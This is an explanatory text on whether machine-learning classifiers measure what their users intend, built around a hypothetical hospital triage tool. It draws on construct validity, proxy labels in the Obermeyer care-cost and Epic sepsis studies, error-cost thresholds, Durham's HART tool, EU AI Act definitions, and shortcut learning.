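| Hypothesis validity | Do they bear out what doctors already know about urgent illness? |
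| Consequential validity | What happens to patients and staff when the hospital uses the measure? |

No single row is enough. Income is a plausible measure of social and economic status because it ranks chief executives above baristas, but it misplaces an artist with a large fortune and a small income. Agreement between measures can also mislead. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest as reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach point out that its scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that rely on arrests, and that this would hide the fault they share in treating arrests as crimes, since police arrest some innocent people and miss many crimes.

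Wallach and colleagues say that checking outputs against a labelled dataset reflects only one, very narrow notion of validity, and an abstract concept has no directly observable, universally agreed labels to check against. They admit that nobody can say exactly when a measure is valid enough, only that higher stakes call for more evidence and a new setting calls for a new check. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), construct validity still receives limited attention in AI evaluation.

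### What the tool does and what it is for

A hospital could define urgency well and still buy a tool whose outputs don't help. Ratti and Zuchowski describe this problem using a distinction from the philosophy of technology. An artefact's effect function is the effect people want its behaviour to have, and its purpose function is the state of affairs to which that effect should contribute. An electric screwdriver's effect function is to tighten or loosen screws, and its purpose function might be to hang a painting. A classifier's effect function is usually to classify or predict. At the hospital, its purpose function is for doctors to reach the patients who would be harmed by waiting.

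A classifier can fit its data well without predicting what its users need to know, as a pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues (2015) shows. A system ranked pneumonia patients who also had asthma as unlikely to die. This was a reasonable summary of the records, because hospitals typically gave asthmatic patients extensive treatment. But triage staff need to know a patient's risk without that treatment to decide who gets it. "Risk of death" could therefore mean the risk under current care or the risk without it. A hospital that used the system to ration beds could have turned away asthmatic patients, whose low death rate depended on hospital treatment.

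Ratti and Zuchowski argue that the remedy is documentation stating that the data reflect deaths under existing treatment, rather than the simpler, more explainable model that Caruana and colleagues suggested. Documentation would catch the problem with less effort, provided somebody thinks to ask how treatment affected the records. If nobody does, checking how the model ranks asthmatic patients may prompt the question, so the hospital has reason to do both.

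Sometimes the purpose is unsound. Ratti and Zuchowski give the example of software meant to detect criminality from photographs of faces, which has no support in established theories of crime. In other cases the outputs conflict with what specialists know. Poore and colleagues (2020) reported that a classifier could recognise 32 types of cancer from traces of microbes in tissue samples, with accuracy between 95% and 100%. Gihawi and colleagues (2023) invalidated the result. Many of the microbes had never been reported in human disease, and some belonged to extreme environments where no humans live. Much of the supposedly microbial DNA could have been human, because databases of microbial DNA contain many mislabelled human sequences. A microbiologist could have pointed out the problem from the list of species, without knowing anything about the model.

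### Whether the input can settle the target

Two patients can have the same pulse and temperature although only one of them is urgent. A classifier that receives only those readings must treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them however long it trains. The Bayes error rate is the lowest error rate that any rule could reach with a given input. For each possible input x, the best rule picks the more common class and gets the rest wrong. With two classes, the rate is

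Σ P(x) · min(P(urgent | x), P(not urgent | x))

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. The table applies this to 10,000 arrivals, with invented figures and on the assumption that someone knows who was really urgent. The last two columns use the hospital's costs instead of counting all errors equally.

| Pulse and temperature | Patients | Urgent | Verdict with fewest errors | Errors | Verdict with lowest cost | Cost |
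|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 8,920 | 10 | Don't flag | 10 | Don't flag | 500 |
| One abnormal | 1,020 | 50 | Don't flag | 50 | Flag | 970 |
| Both abnormal | 60 | 40 | Flag | 20 | Flag | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | | 80 | | 1,490 |

The Bayes error rate is 80 in 10,000, or 0.8%, only slightly better than the 1% error rate of a rule that never flags anyone, since 1% of these patients are urgent. The rule with the fewest errors misses 60 of the 100 urgent patients and has a cost of 3,020, while the rule with the lowest cost misses only 10 but makes 1,000 errors in all. The useful limit for this hospital is therefore the lowest reachable cost. If 10 missed patients in 10,000 is too many, more training on these two readings won't help, and the nurse will have to take another measurement, such as blood oxygen. Extra input can lower the limit and never raises it, though a model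 may not use that input well.

In practice nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and detailed inputs rarely repeat. The error rate of the best model so far gives only an upper bound on the limit, subject to sampling error.

Expert reviewers can provide another clue if the hospital asks them to judge each case twice, first from the nurse's readings alone and then from the full record. If they disagree at first but agree once they see the record, the input contained too little information. Papenmeier and colleagues deliberately produced such disagreement. They took product descriptions whose writers had been asked to describe either a laptop or a jacket, so the right answer was known, and showed single sentences from them to 54 people. The answers split about evenly for "I am going to buy a new cheap one", which came from a description of a laptop. The full descriptions, which averaged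 3.7 sentences, usually made the product clear.

If the doctors still disagree after reading the full record, they may mean different things by "urgent". More reviewers won't necessarily help. Papenmeier and colleagues cite work by Pavlick and colleagues in which the rate of disagreement usually stayed the same however many annotations they collected. Papenmeier and colleagues also mention a dataset that labels a news headline about keeping a clear mindset during school as "college", although "education" would fit as well. Reading the whole article might not settle which label is right, because the categories overlap. The hospital would have to rewrite its definition of "urgent", or split it into separate targets and test each one.

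### What users take a flag to mean

The lowest-cost rule in the table flags 90 of the 100 urgent patients, so its sensitivity is 90%. It leaves alone 8,910 of the 9,900 others, so its specificity, the share of non-urgent patients it correctly passes over, is also 90%. A nurse who hears these figures may expect nine flags in ten to be real emergencies. In fact the rule flags 1,080 patients, of whom 90 are urgent, or about 8%. Written as probabilities, the calculation is

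P(urgent | flag) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083

Most flags are false because there are 99 non-urgent patients for every urgent one, and the classifier flags a tenth of the non-urgent patients. On a ward where 20% of patients were urgent, 69% of flags would be true at the same sensitivity and specificity. This is one reason the statement has to name the population.

A nurse who expected 90% may conclude that the tool is broken, or she may treat every flag as a near-certain diagnosis. Neither reaction fits the hospital's criterion, under which the rule costs 1,490, compared with 5,000 for never calling a doctor and 9,900 for calling one to every patient. The hospital should also compare the rule with its nurses' unaided judgement, which is surely better than never calling or always calling. Staff would be better served by instructions stating plainly that about one flagged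 patient in twelve is urgent.

Users' impressions of accuracy also depend on which mistakes they notice. In their main experiment, Papenmeier and colleagues showed 225 people invented classifiers that sorted sentences by whether they were about laptops or jackets. Each person saw how one classifier had labelled 30 sentences. Three of the classifiers made eight mistakes each, so they were all 73% accurate, but their mistakes were on different kinds of sentence.

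| Where the classifier went wrong | True accuracy | Average accuracy that participants perceived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mistakes on easy sentences | 73% | 66% |
| 8 mistakes on difficult sentences | 73% | 73% |
| 8 mistakes on sentences nobody could settle | 73% | 78% |
| No mistakes, mixed sentences | 100% | 82% |
| No mistakes, easy sentences only | 100% | 95% |

When in doubt, participants tended to side with the classifier. Of the ten sentences that nobody could settle, one classifier got only two right, yet people agreed with it 67% of the time. A tool can therefore seem good because its mistakes are hard to spot, which is a poor reason for a hospital to trust it. The exact percentages may not carry over to a clinic, because the sentences were about shopping, wrong answers harmed nobody, and attention checks that required a "no" may have lowered the ratings slightly. The results still suggest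 that a satisfaction survey can't replace the written criterion. If obvious mistakes matter more to the hospital, perhaps because they make nurses ignore later flags, it can give them more weight in the statement.

### Intended purpose and intended use in law

For some systems, the law requires the seller, rather than the user, to write a version of this statement. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents count as evidence of that purpose. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a high test score counts as performance in the legal sense only if it bears on the intended use. *Article 3* kept the same wording for intended purpose after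 the EU amended the Act in 2026.

The Act also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A plausible example is a busy nurse who stops examining patients the system has not flagged. Someone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of staff who break the maker's terms by using a general office assistant to screen job applications.

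*Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the European Commission's *Article 15* summary adds that providers must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The opening requirement sets no percentage, and what is appropriate has to depend on the system's purpose. A provider that declares overall accuracy for the triage tool could report 99% even if the tool never flags anybody.

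These duties do not apply yet. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under the Act's Annex I, which covers products that already have EU safety rules. Either date could apply to a triage tool, depending on whether it counts as a stand-alone system or as part of a medical device. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists late technical standards among the reasons compliance has been harder than expected.

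In the United States the corresponding term is intended use. Federal rules on device labelling tie it to the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling, which regulators can infer from the label, advertising and the product's design. Ratti and Zuchowski note that in 2019 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, stressed that developers should specify how a system contributes to care, for example whether it diagnoses, drives clinical decisions or only informs them. If the hospital buys a tool meant to inform its nurses and then lets the flag alone decide who sees a doctor, it can't rely on the seller's tests, because evidence that a tool informs decisions well doesn't show that it can safely drive them.

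## Tracing what the labels and the loss reward

The hospital's managers now have a written statement of what they mean by "urgent" and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Before they buy a triage tool, they need to compare that statement with the tool's internal criterion. The seller's description is a poor guide, because a seller can call almost any output "urgency". An auditor has to work out the criterion from records of the labels, the loss and the threshold.

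### What to look for in the records

Suppose the label was "admitted to intensive care within 24 hours". The auditor should first find out who produced it. A doctor decided on each admission, so the label depends on that doctor's judgement and on whether a bed was free. The auditor should also check when staff entered the training inputs. If they entered any after the nurse took the patient's pulse and temperature, the tool will perform worse at the front desk than in its tests. The purpose of the record can also affect the label, since a clerk who records admissions for billing may use an insurer's categories instead of a doctor's.

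Some patients have no usable label. A patient who went home and died there may appear in the data as "not admitted", which training treats as "not urgent". Such gaps are easy to miss because the label field isn't blank.

The auditor then needs to know whether training penalised a missed admission more than a false alarm, and who chose the threshold. If nobody chose, the software's defaults probably applied, and these often treat all errors as equally bad. Hand calls this assumption arbitrary and suspects that it is rarely appropriate, although he and a colleague found that most studies comparing classifiers had made it.

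### Care costs in place of care needs

American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. The help is expensive, so they use software to decide who should get it. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had unusually good access to its inputs, scores and label, and to the patients' later health records. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the paper for data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

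The sample, from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The tool was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but its label was each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and left out race. Measured by the label, the tool treated Black and White patients almost equally. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had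 worse diabetes, blood pressure and anaemia at the same score.

Both results are possible because spending depends on more than illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. They generated less spending on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that poor patients may still struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, and that race can affect how doctors treat patients and how much patients trust their doctors. A tool that predicted spending accurately would therefore understate Black patients' needs. Leaving race out of the inputs couldn't prevent this, because the difference was in the label.

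To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a tool without this gap. They replaced White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure is a benchmark that changing the label would not necessarily achieve, because the swaps relied on patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which is not available in advance.

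A second experiment shows the effect of changing the label. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label, and tested them on a held-out third of the data. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label used in training | Share who were Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
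| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The models trained on total cost and on chronic conditions each captured their own label better than the other models did. A developer who compared the models only on total cost would choose the one trained on total cost, and would not learn from that comparison that the one trained on chronic conditions selected nearly twice as large a share of Black patients.

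There was some reason to choose cost as the label, since the programme aimed partly to save money and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading tools by how well they predicted cost. For an insurer that only wants to forecast next year's bills, cost is the target itself, not a proxy. But programmes like this one mainly work by preventing medical crises, and the evidence is that they don't reduce costs overall.

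Doctors corrected only a little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black; the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the label to one that combined health with cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

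### Sepsis labels made from doctors' orders

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and each hour's delay in treating it is associated with a 4% increase in deaths. An alert is therefore most useful before doctors have begun to act. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Its inputs included antibiotic prescriptions. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected it.

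Researchers usually judge such models by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early evaluations. In 2021 Wong and others measured an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In 2024 Kamran and others counted only predictions made before treatment began, and the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. This drop would be expected if much of the model's apparent skill depended on what doctors had already done.

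Other evaluations reported better results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for this first version. Dutta and colleagues trace a result of 0.83 to a study that took its label from diagnosis codes, so some of the spread may come from the labels rather than the model or the hospitals.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the new version's AUROC was still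 0.80 to 0.90, so the sharp drop that Kamran and others reported did not recur. Wong and colleagues say the new version addressed earlier concerns about the model's methods. But Dutta and colleagues list medication among its inputs, so an auditor would want to know which medicines these are. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

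The label still depends on what doctors do. Both research teams used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. Computers can't detect suspicion directly, so Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected if staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics within set times. A patient whose sepsis nobody treats therefore counts as not having it. If the model flags this patient and the doctors ignore the alert, the evaluation counts the alert as a false alarm, even though this is the patient the hospital most needs to find.

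Alerts can also distort the label in the model's favour. If a doctor responds to an alert by ordering a culture and antibiotics, those orders help make the label positive, whether or not the patient has an infection. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but the effect was probably small. They found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

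Dutta and colleagues avoided this risk by hiding the scores from clinicians. They ran the new version on 198,494 visits in one Massachusetts health system in 2024 and evaluated the same scores against three official definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Visits counted as sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and building models | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
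| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels, but its ranking of patients was most accurate when judged by SEP-1, which counts fewer than half as many cases. Two hospitals could quote 0.94 and 0.85 for the same model on the same patients, depending on which definition they used.

The team also repeated the test on predictions made before treatment. Counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture made little or no difference to the AUROC. Counting only those made before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75 for Sepsis-3. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before doctors recognised sepsis. That conclusion seems too generous if ordering a lactate test is a sign of recognition. However,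 another measure, which reflects the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, improved with the lactate cut-off, perhaps because the mix of remaining patients had changed.

Measured performance also depends on the unit of scoring. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but many evaluations judge each patient by the highest score of the whole stay. Wong and colleagues set thresholds that caught 60% of septic patients, and 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. At the same thresholds, sepsis followed within four hours of only 2% to 4% of high scores. Nurses who receive every alert will care more about the lower figures.

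### Deaths that treatment prevented

The labels in the pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues were accurate, and death was the outcome the hospitals wanted to prevent. The asthmatic patients' low death rate was misleading only because it included the effect of their intensive treatment.

To separate the risk under current care from the risk without treatment, let T = 1 if a patient receives intensive treatment and T = 0 otherwise. Write Y₁ = 1 if the patient would die with the treatment, and Y₀ = 1 if the patient would die without it. Hospital records can show only one of these outcomes for each patient. The recorded death rate for patients of type x is therefore a mixture:

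P(death | x) = P(T=1 | x) · P(Y₁=1 | x, T=1) + P(T=0 | x) · P(Y₀=1 | x, T=0)

The table uses invented figures, and assumes that within each group the doctors chose whom to treat at random.

| | Pneumonia with asthma | Pneumonia without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Share who receive intensive treatment | 95% | 10% |
| Death rate with it | 5% | 4% |
| Death rate without it | 20% | 10% |
| Recorded death rate | 5.75% | 9.4% |

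A model that fits these records perfectly will rank the asthmatic patients as safer, although without intensive treatment they are twice as likely to die. Testing it on held-back patients will not reveal the problem, because those patients received the same care. More data will make the estimate of 5.75% more precise but will not correct the ranking.

If beds are scarce, the hospital may care most about how much difference treatment makes. In this example, treatment prevents 15 deaths per 100 asthmatic patients and 6 per 100 other patients. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly point out that finding the patients who would benefit most from care programmes is a causal question, which health systems turn into a prediction problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

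The records may not supply the missing 20%, which has to come from the few asthmatic patients who went without intensive treatment. Doctors don't choose those patients at random. If they withheld intensive treatment only from mild cases, the deaths in that group would understate the risk of withholding it from the others. If they treated every asthmatic patient intensively, the records would contain no information about patients who went without it, and the hospital would have to rely on trials or on what doctors know about asthma.

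The same problem could affect a sepsis alert that works. If an early warning leads to treatment that prevents organ failure, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, and the evaluation counts the alert as false.

### Drawing the causes of a label

Kusner and Loftus, in a 2020 essay, recommend drawing a causal model, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. For the care programme, illness and access to care each have an arrow to cost, and race has an arrow to access. In the pneumonia case, asthma affects the risk of death both directly and through the treatment it prompts. For sepsis, an arrow runs from infection to the doctor's suspicion, and another from that suspicion to the antibiotics that help define the label. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input, so the doctor's suspicion affected both the model's prediction and the label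 it was compared with.

An auditor can use the diagram to decide what to request, such as treatment records in the pneumonia case. The diagram also helps when an important cause is missing from the data. Kusner and Loftus give access to care as an example, and suggest checking how much the conclusions would change under different assumptions about unmeasured factors.

Suppose, as a crude model, that spending is proportional to illness, but one group receives a fraction *a* of the care that equally ill people in another group receive. At the same predicted cost, the first group is 1/*a* times as ill as the second. If *a* is 0.9, its members are 11% sicker, and if *a* is 0.6, they are 67% sicker. The gap at the 97th percentile, 4.8 conditions against 3.8, would correspond to a value of about 0.79. The real relation between illness and spending is surely less simple, but the calculation shows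 how a moderate difference in access could produce a gap of that size.

Data alone can't establish that a diagram is right, because several diagrams usually fit the same data. Experiments can test some of the arrows. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. More of those who saw a Black doctor took up recommended preventive care, which is good evidence that people's use of care depends on more than how ill they are. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note, however, that claims about what would have happened to someone under different conditions generally rest on assumptions that no data can check. The death rate without treatment in the pneumonia table is a figure of this kind, so an auditor who estimates one should state the assumptions behind it.

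### From the costs of errors to a threshold

Even a label that matches the target leaves open how bad each mistake is. The comparison of expected costs that gave the hospital its threshold of about 2% works for any pair of costs. Let p be the probability that a case is positive, meaning that it has the property the user wants to detect. Write c_FP for the cost of a false positive, or false alarm, and c_FN for the cost of a false negative, or missed case. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

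p · c_FN > (1 − p) · c_FP

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

For the bank in the loan example, flagging an application means refusing it. A wrongly refused loan costs 5,000 and a missed default costs 50,000, so the threshold is 5,000/55,000, or about 9%. The bank should therefore refuse an applicant with a 10% chance of default.

An auditor can also work backwards from a classifier's threshold to how it weighs the two kinds of error. A threshold of t makes sense if a missed case is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. If the bank's software refuses only applicants whose chance of default is above 50%, it treats a missed default as no worse than a lost customer, which the bank's managers may never have intended.

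The formula works only if the scores are real probabilities. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 from Epic's model does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different balance of errors. It would also be a mistake to infer the threshold from the share of alerts that are correct, because that share is an average over everyone flagged. If higher scores mean higher risk, patients just above the threshold have a lower risk than that average.

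Developers can build the costs into training instead. They give each positive example a weight of c_FN and each negative example a weight of c_FP. With a suitable loss, such as log loss, the model's score then approximates

p′ = c_FN · p / (c_FN · p + c_FP · (1 − p))

This exceeds one half exactly when p exceeds the threshold above. A cut-off of 0.5 in the software therefore does not prove that anyone treated the errors as equal, so the auditor also has to check the weights.

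It is easy to count the costs twice. Suppose one team at the bank trains the model with weights of ten to one, and another team, unaware of this, applies the 9% threshold to its scores. Each choice looks sensible on its own, but together they make the bank refuse anyone whose real chance of default is above 1/101, or about 1%.

Hand adds that the relative costs of errors may change over time. If interest rates rise and each good loan earns more, refusing a good borrower becomes more expensive and the threshold should go up. Staff can change a threshold quickly, but costs that developers built into training remain until somebody retrains the model or corrects its scores.

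### Error costs as police policy

In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, launched the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), developed with Cambridge University, to support officers' decisions about people they had arrested. According to *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018), HART forecast whether a person would commit a serious offence within two years (high risk), only a less serious one (moderate risk) or none (low risk). It combined the votes of 509 decision trees (series of if-then rules) trained on 104,000 custody decisions made between 2008 and 2012.

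The labels came from the force's own records, so someone who offended in another part of the country, or whom the police never caught, might appear to have committed no offence. People who stayed in jail had no observable outcome and therefore no label. The inputs included postcodes, and Scantamburlo and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which a high-risk area attracts closer scrutiny, which could lead to more recorded offences there and seem to confirm the forecasts.

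The force made it an explicit matter of policy how bad each kind of error was, and senior officers helped to decide this before anyone built the model. They treated a "dangerous error", in which the tool underrates the risk of a future serious offender, as worse than a "cautious error", in which it overrates someone's risk. Scantamburlo and colleagues explain that developers can build this judgement into training by making the outcome that is worse to miss more common in the training data than it really was, which works like the weights described above.

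HART's developers reported about two cautious errors for each dangerous one. The published results roughly match that ratio if every forecast that was too high counts as cautious and every one that was too low counts as dangerous. The first column below comes from the data used to build the tool, with each tree tested on cases left out of that tree's training. The second comes from 14,882 later decisions made in 2013.

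| | 2008–2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 20.8% | 25.8% |
| Forecasts that were too low | 10.7% | 11.4% |
| Cautious errors per dangerous error | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Serious offenders whom the tool rated high risk | 72.6% | 52.8% |
| High-risk forecasts followed by a serious offence | 48.5% | 33.8% |

The officers' error counts don't show that they considered a dangerous error twice as bad, because such counts depend on how common the target is and how well the inputs reveal it, as well as on the cost settings. The hospital's lowest-cost rule made 990 unnecessary calls and missed 10 urgent patients, a ratio of 99 to 1, although the managers had set the costs at 50 to 1. An auditor who wants to know what the officers valued needs the cost settings themselves.

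In 2013 HART classified 62.8% of people correctly, whereas rating everyone moderate would have been correct for 48.4%. Two-thirds of its high-risk forecasts were not followed by a serious offence. By the officers' standard, some of these errors were acceptable because they came from trying to miss fewer dangerous people. But the share of serious offenders whom the tool rated high risk fell from 73% to 53% between the two sets of data, and a preference for caution does not explain that. The weights given to different errors in training shaped the errors on past cases but did not guarantee the same balance on new ones.

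People whose risk the tool overestimated had reason to weigh the errors differently. The force had introduced HART as part of a scheme that offered moderate-risk offenders an alternative to prosecution, so someone wrongly rated high risk could presumably miss out on that alternative.

In HART, "low risk" meant no offence of any kind, and by that definition the low-risk forecasts were right 79% of the time. A press report cited by Scantamburlo and colleagues used yet another standard when it said the forecasts had proved accurate 98% of the time. About 98% of the people rated low risk did not go on to commit a serious offence.

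## Testing which rule the model has learned

Suppose the hospital finds a triage tool trained with good labels and sensible penalties. A panel of doctors reviewed every training patient's full record, and training penalised a missed emergency fifty times as heavily as an unnecessary call. The tool may still have learned something other than urgency. If nurses check the pulse twice when a patient looks ill, the number of readings correlates with urgency, and a tool that counted readings could score well without using the pulse itself. It would fail at a hospital where nurses check everyone twice. Such a rule is called a shortcut because it relies on a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but is not the target. An auditor may be able to tell from the training records that the cue was available, but has to examine the trained model to find out whether it relies on the cue.

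### Why many rules fit the same data

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network could have sorted them by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to sort them by location.

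Every label in this experiment was correct. More test pictures with the old arrangement would not have exposed the shortcut, because all three rules give the same answers on them. This is a practical form of the disjunction problem. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have learned this shortcut. But such networks often rely on texture instead, and may classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

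In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-back data. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person at first infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early infections therefore grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and early case counts reveal this rate but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Yet about 30% of the population would have the infection at the peak in the first case, and under 5% in the second.

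Image classifiers that score almost the same on a standard test can differ more on altered images. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one network on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test was of little use in predicting its score on the pixelated images.

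An auditor therefore has to test the very copy that the hospital will use, and test again whenever somebody retrains it. A retrained copy may have the same test score and a different shortcut. (Language models vary in this way too: copies of one model with similar test scores relied to very different degrees on associations between gender and occupation.)

### Fifty cases that separate two rules

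Suppose a clinic tests an X-ray classifier on 1,000 images, half of them from patients with a disease. The images come from two machines that print letters on them in different styles. Machine A took 475 of the 500 images of diseased patients, and machine B took 475 of the other 500, so the lettering style matches the diagnosis in 950 images. A "cue rule" uses only the lettering and classifies every image from machine A as diseased. A "target rule" uses the lungs and is wrong 5% of the time, whichever machine took the image.

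| | Lettering agrees with diagnosis (950 images) | Lettering conflicts with diagnosis (50 images) | All 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue rule: images right | 950 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 950 (95%) |
| Target rule: images right | about 902 (95%) | about 48 (95%) | 950 (95%) |

The overall scores are identical, but the scores on the 50 conflict cases differ almost as much as they could. Many real models use both the cue and the target. If a model's accuracy is *a* where the cue agrees with the class and *c* where it conflicts, its overall accuracy is 0.95*a* + 0.05*c*. Raising *c* from 0 to 50% therefore adds only 2.5 percentage points to the overall score, which a developer might easily attribute to chance.

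Fifty cases are enough to tell an accuracy of 0% from one of 95%, but too few to measure a mixture precisely. A model that gets 30 of the 50 right could have a true accuracy from about 46% to 74%. If the cue had agreed with the diagnosis in 99% of the images, there would be only ten conflict cases, and a model that got six of them right could have a true accuracy from about 30% to 90%.

If the disease were harder to see, so that a rule based on the lungs was right only 90% of the time, the cue rule would have the better test score. Training would then favour the cue rule, and more data from the same two machines would not help. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, as distinct from underspecification, where a rule based on the target would score as well as the cue rule. They mention a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around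 suspicious lesions. The ink may have reflected things the doctors knew that did not show in the photograph, in which case a model would have had to use it to get the best possible test score.

Researchers often build conflict cases deliberately. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) uses Waterbirds, a benchmark that combines pictures of birds with land or water backgrounds. It also introduces Pawrious, a benchmark of computer-generated pictures of companion and working dogs in a jungle or in snow. Both test sets include all four combinations of class and background, so a developer can report accuracy on the worst group as well as the average.

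A conflict set covers only the cues its builder thought of. Moving the stars and moons around exposes a rule based on location, but a network that counted white pixels would pass that test. Conflict cases can also be hard for an unrelated reason. For example, cows may be further from the camera in beach photographs than in grass ones, so a drop in accuracy might come from the distance. Auditors should match conflict cases to ordinary ones in every other respect they can, or at least compare the model with people on the same images.

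Geirhos and colleagues say that a good test of this kind must differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined right answer, and be hard enough that most current models struggle. White noise, for instance, is not a good test because it has no right answer. The difficulty requirement makes sense for a benchmark that ranks new models, but an auditor needs to know about one model and one cue, so a test that the model passes easily is also informative.

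The cue rule and the target rule would also give different results on other tests. The table assumes that the classes are equally common and that each rule guesses when the evidence it needs is missing.

| Test | What the auditor measures | Cue rule | Target rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue removed | Share right | 50% | 95% |
| Cue alone | Share that match the original diagnosis | 95% | 50% |
| Only the target edited | Share of outputs that change | 0% | About 90% |
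| New site, where cue and class are unrelated | Share right | 50% | 95% |
| Subgroups by cue and class | Share right in the worst group | 0% | 95% |

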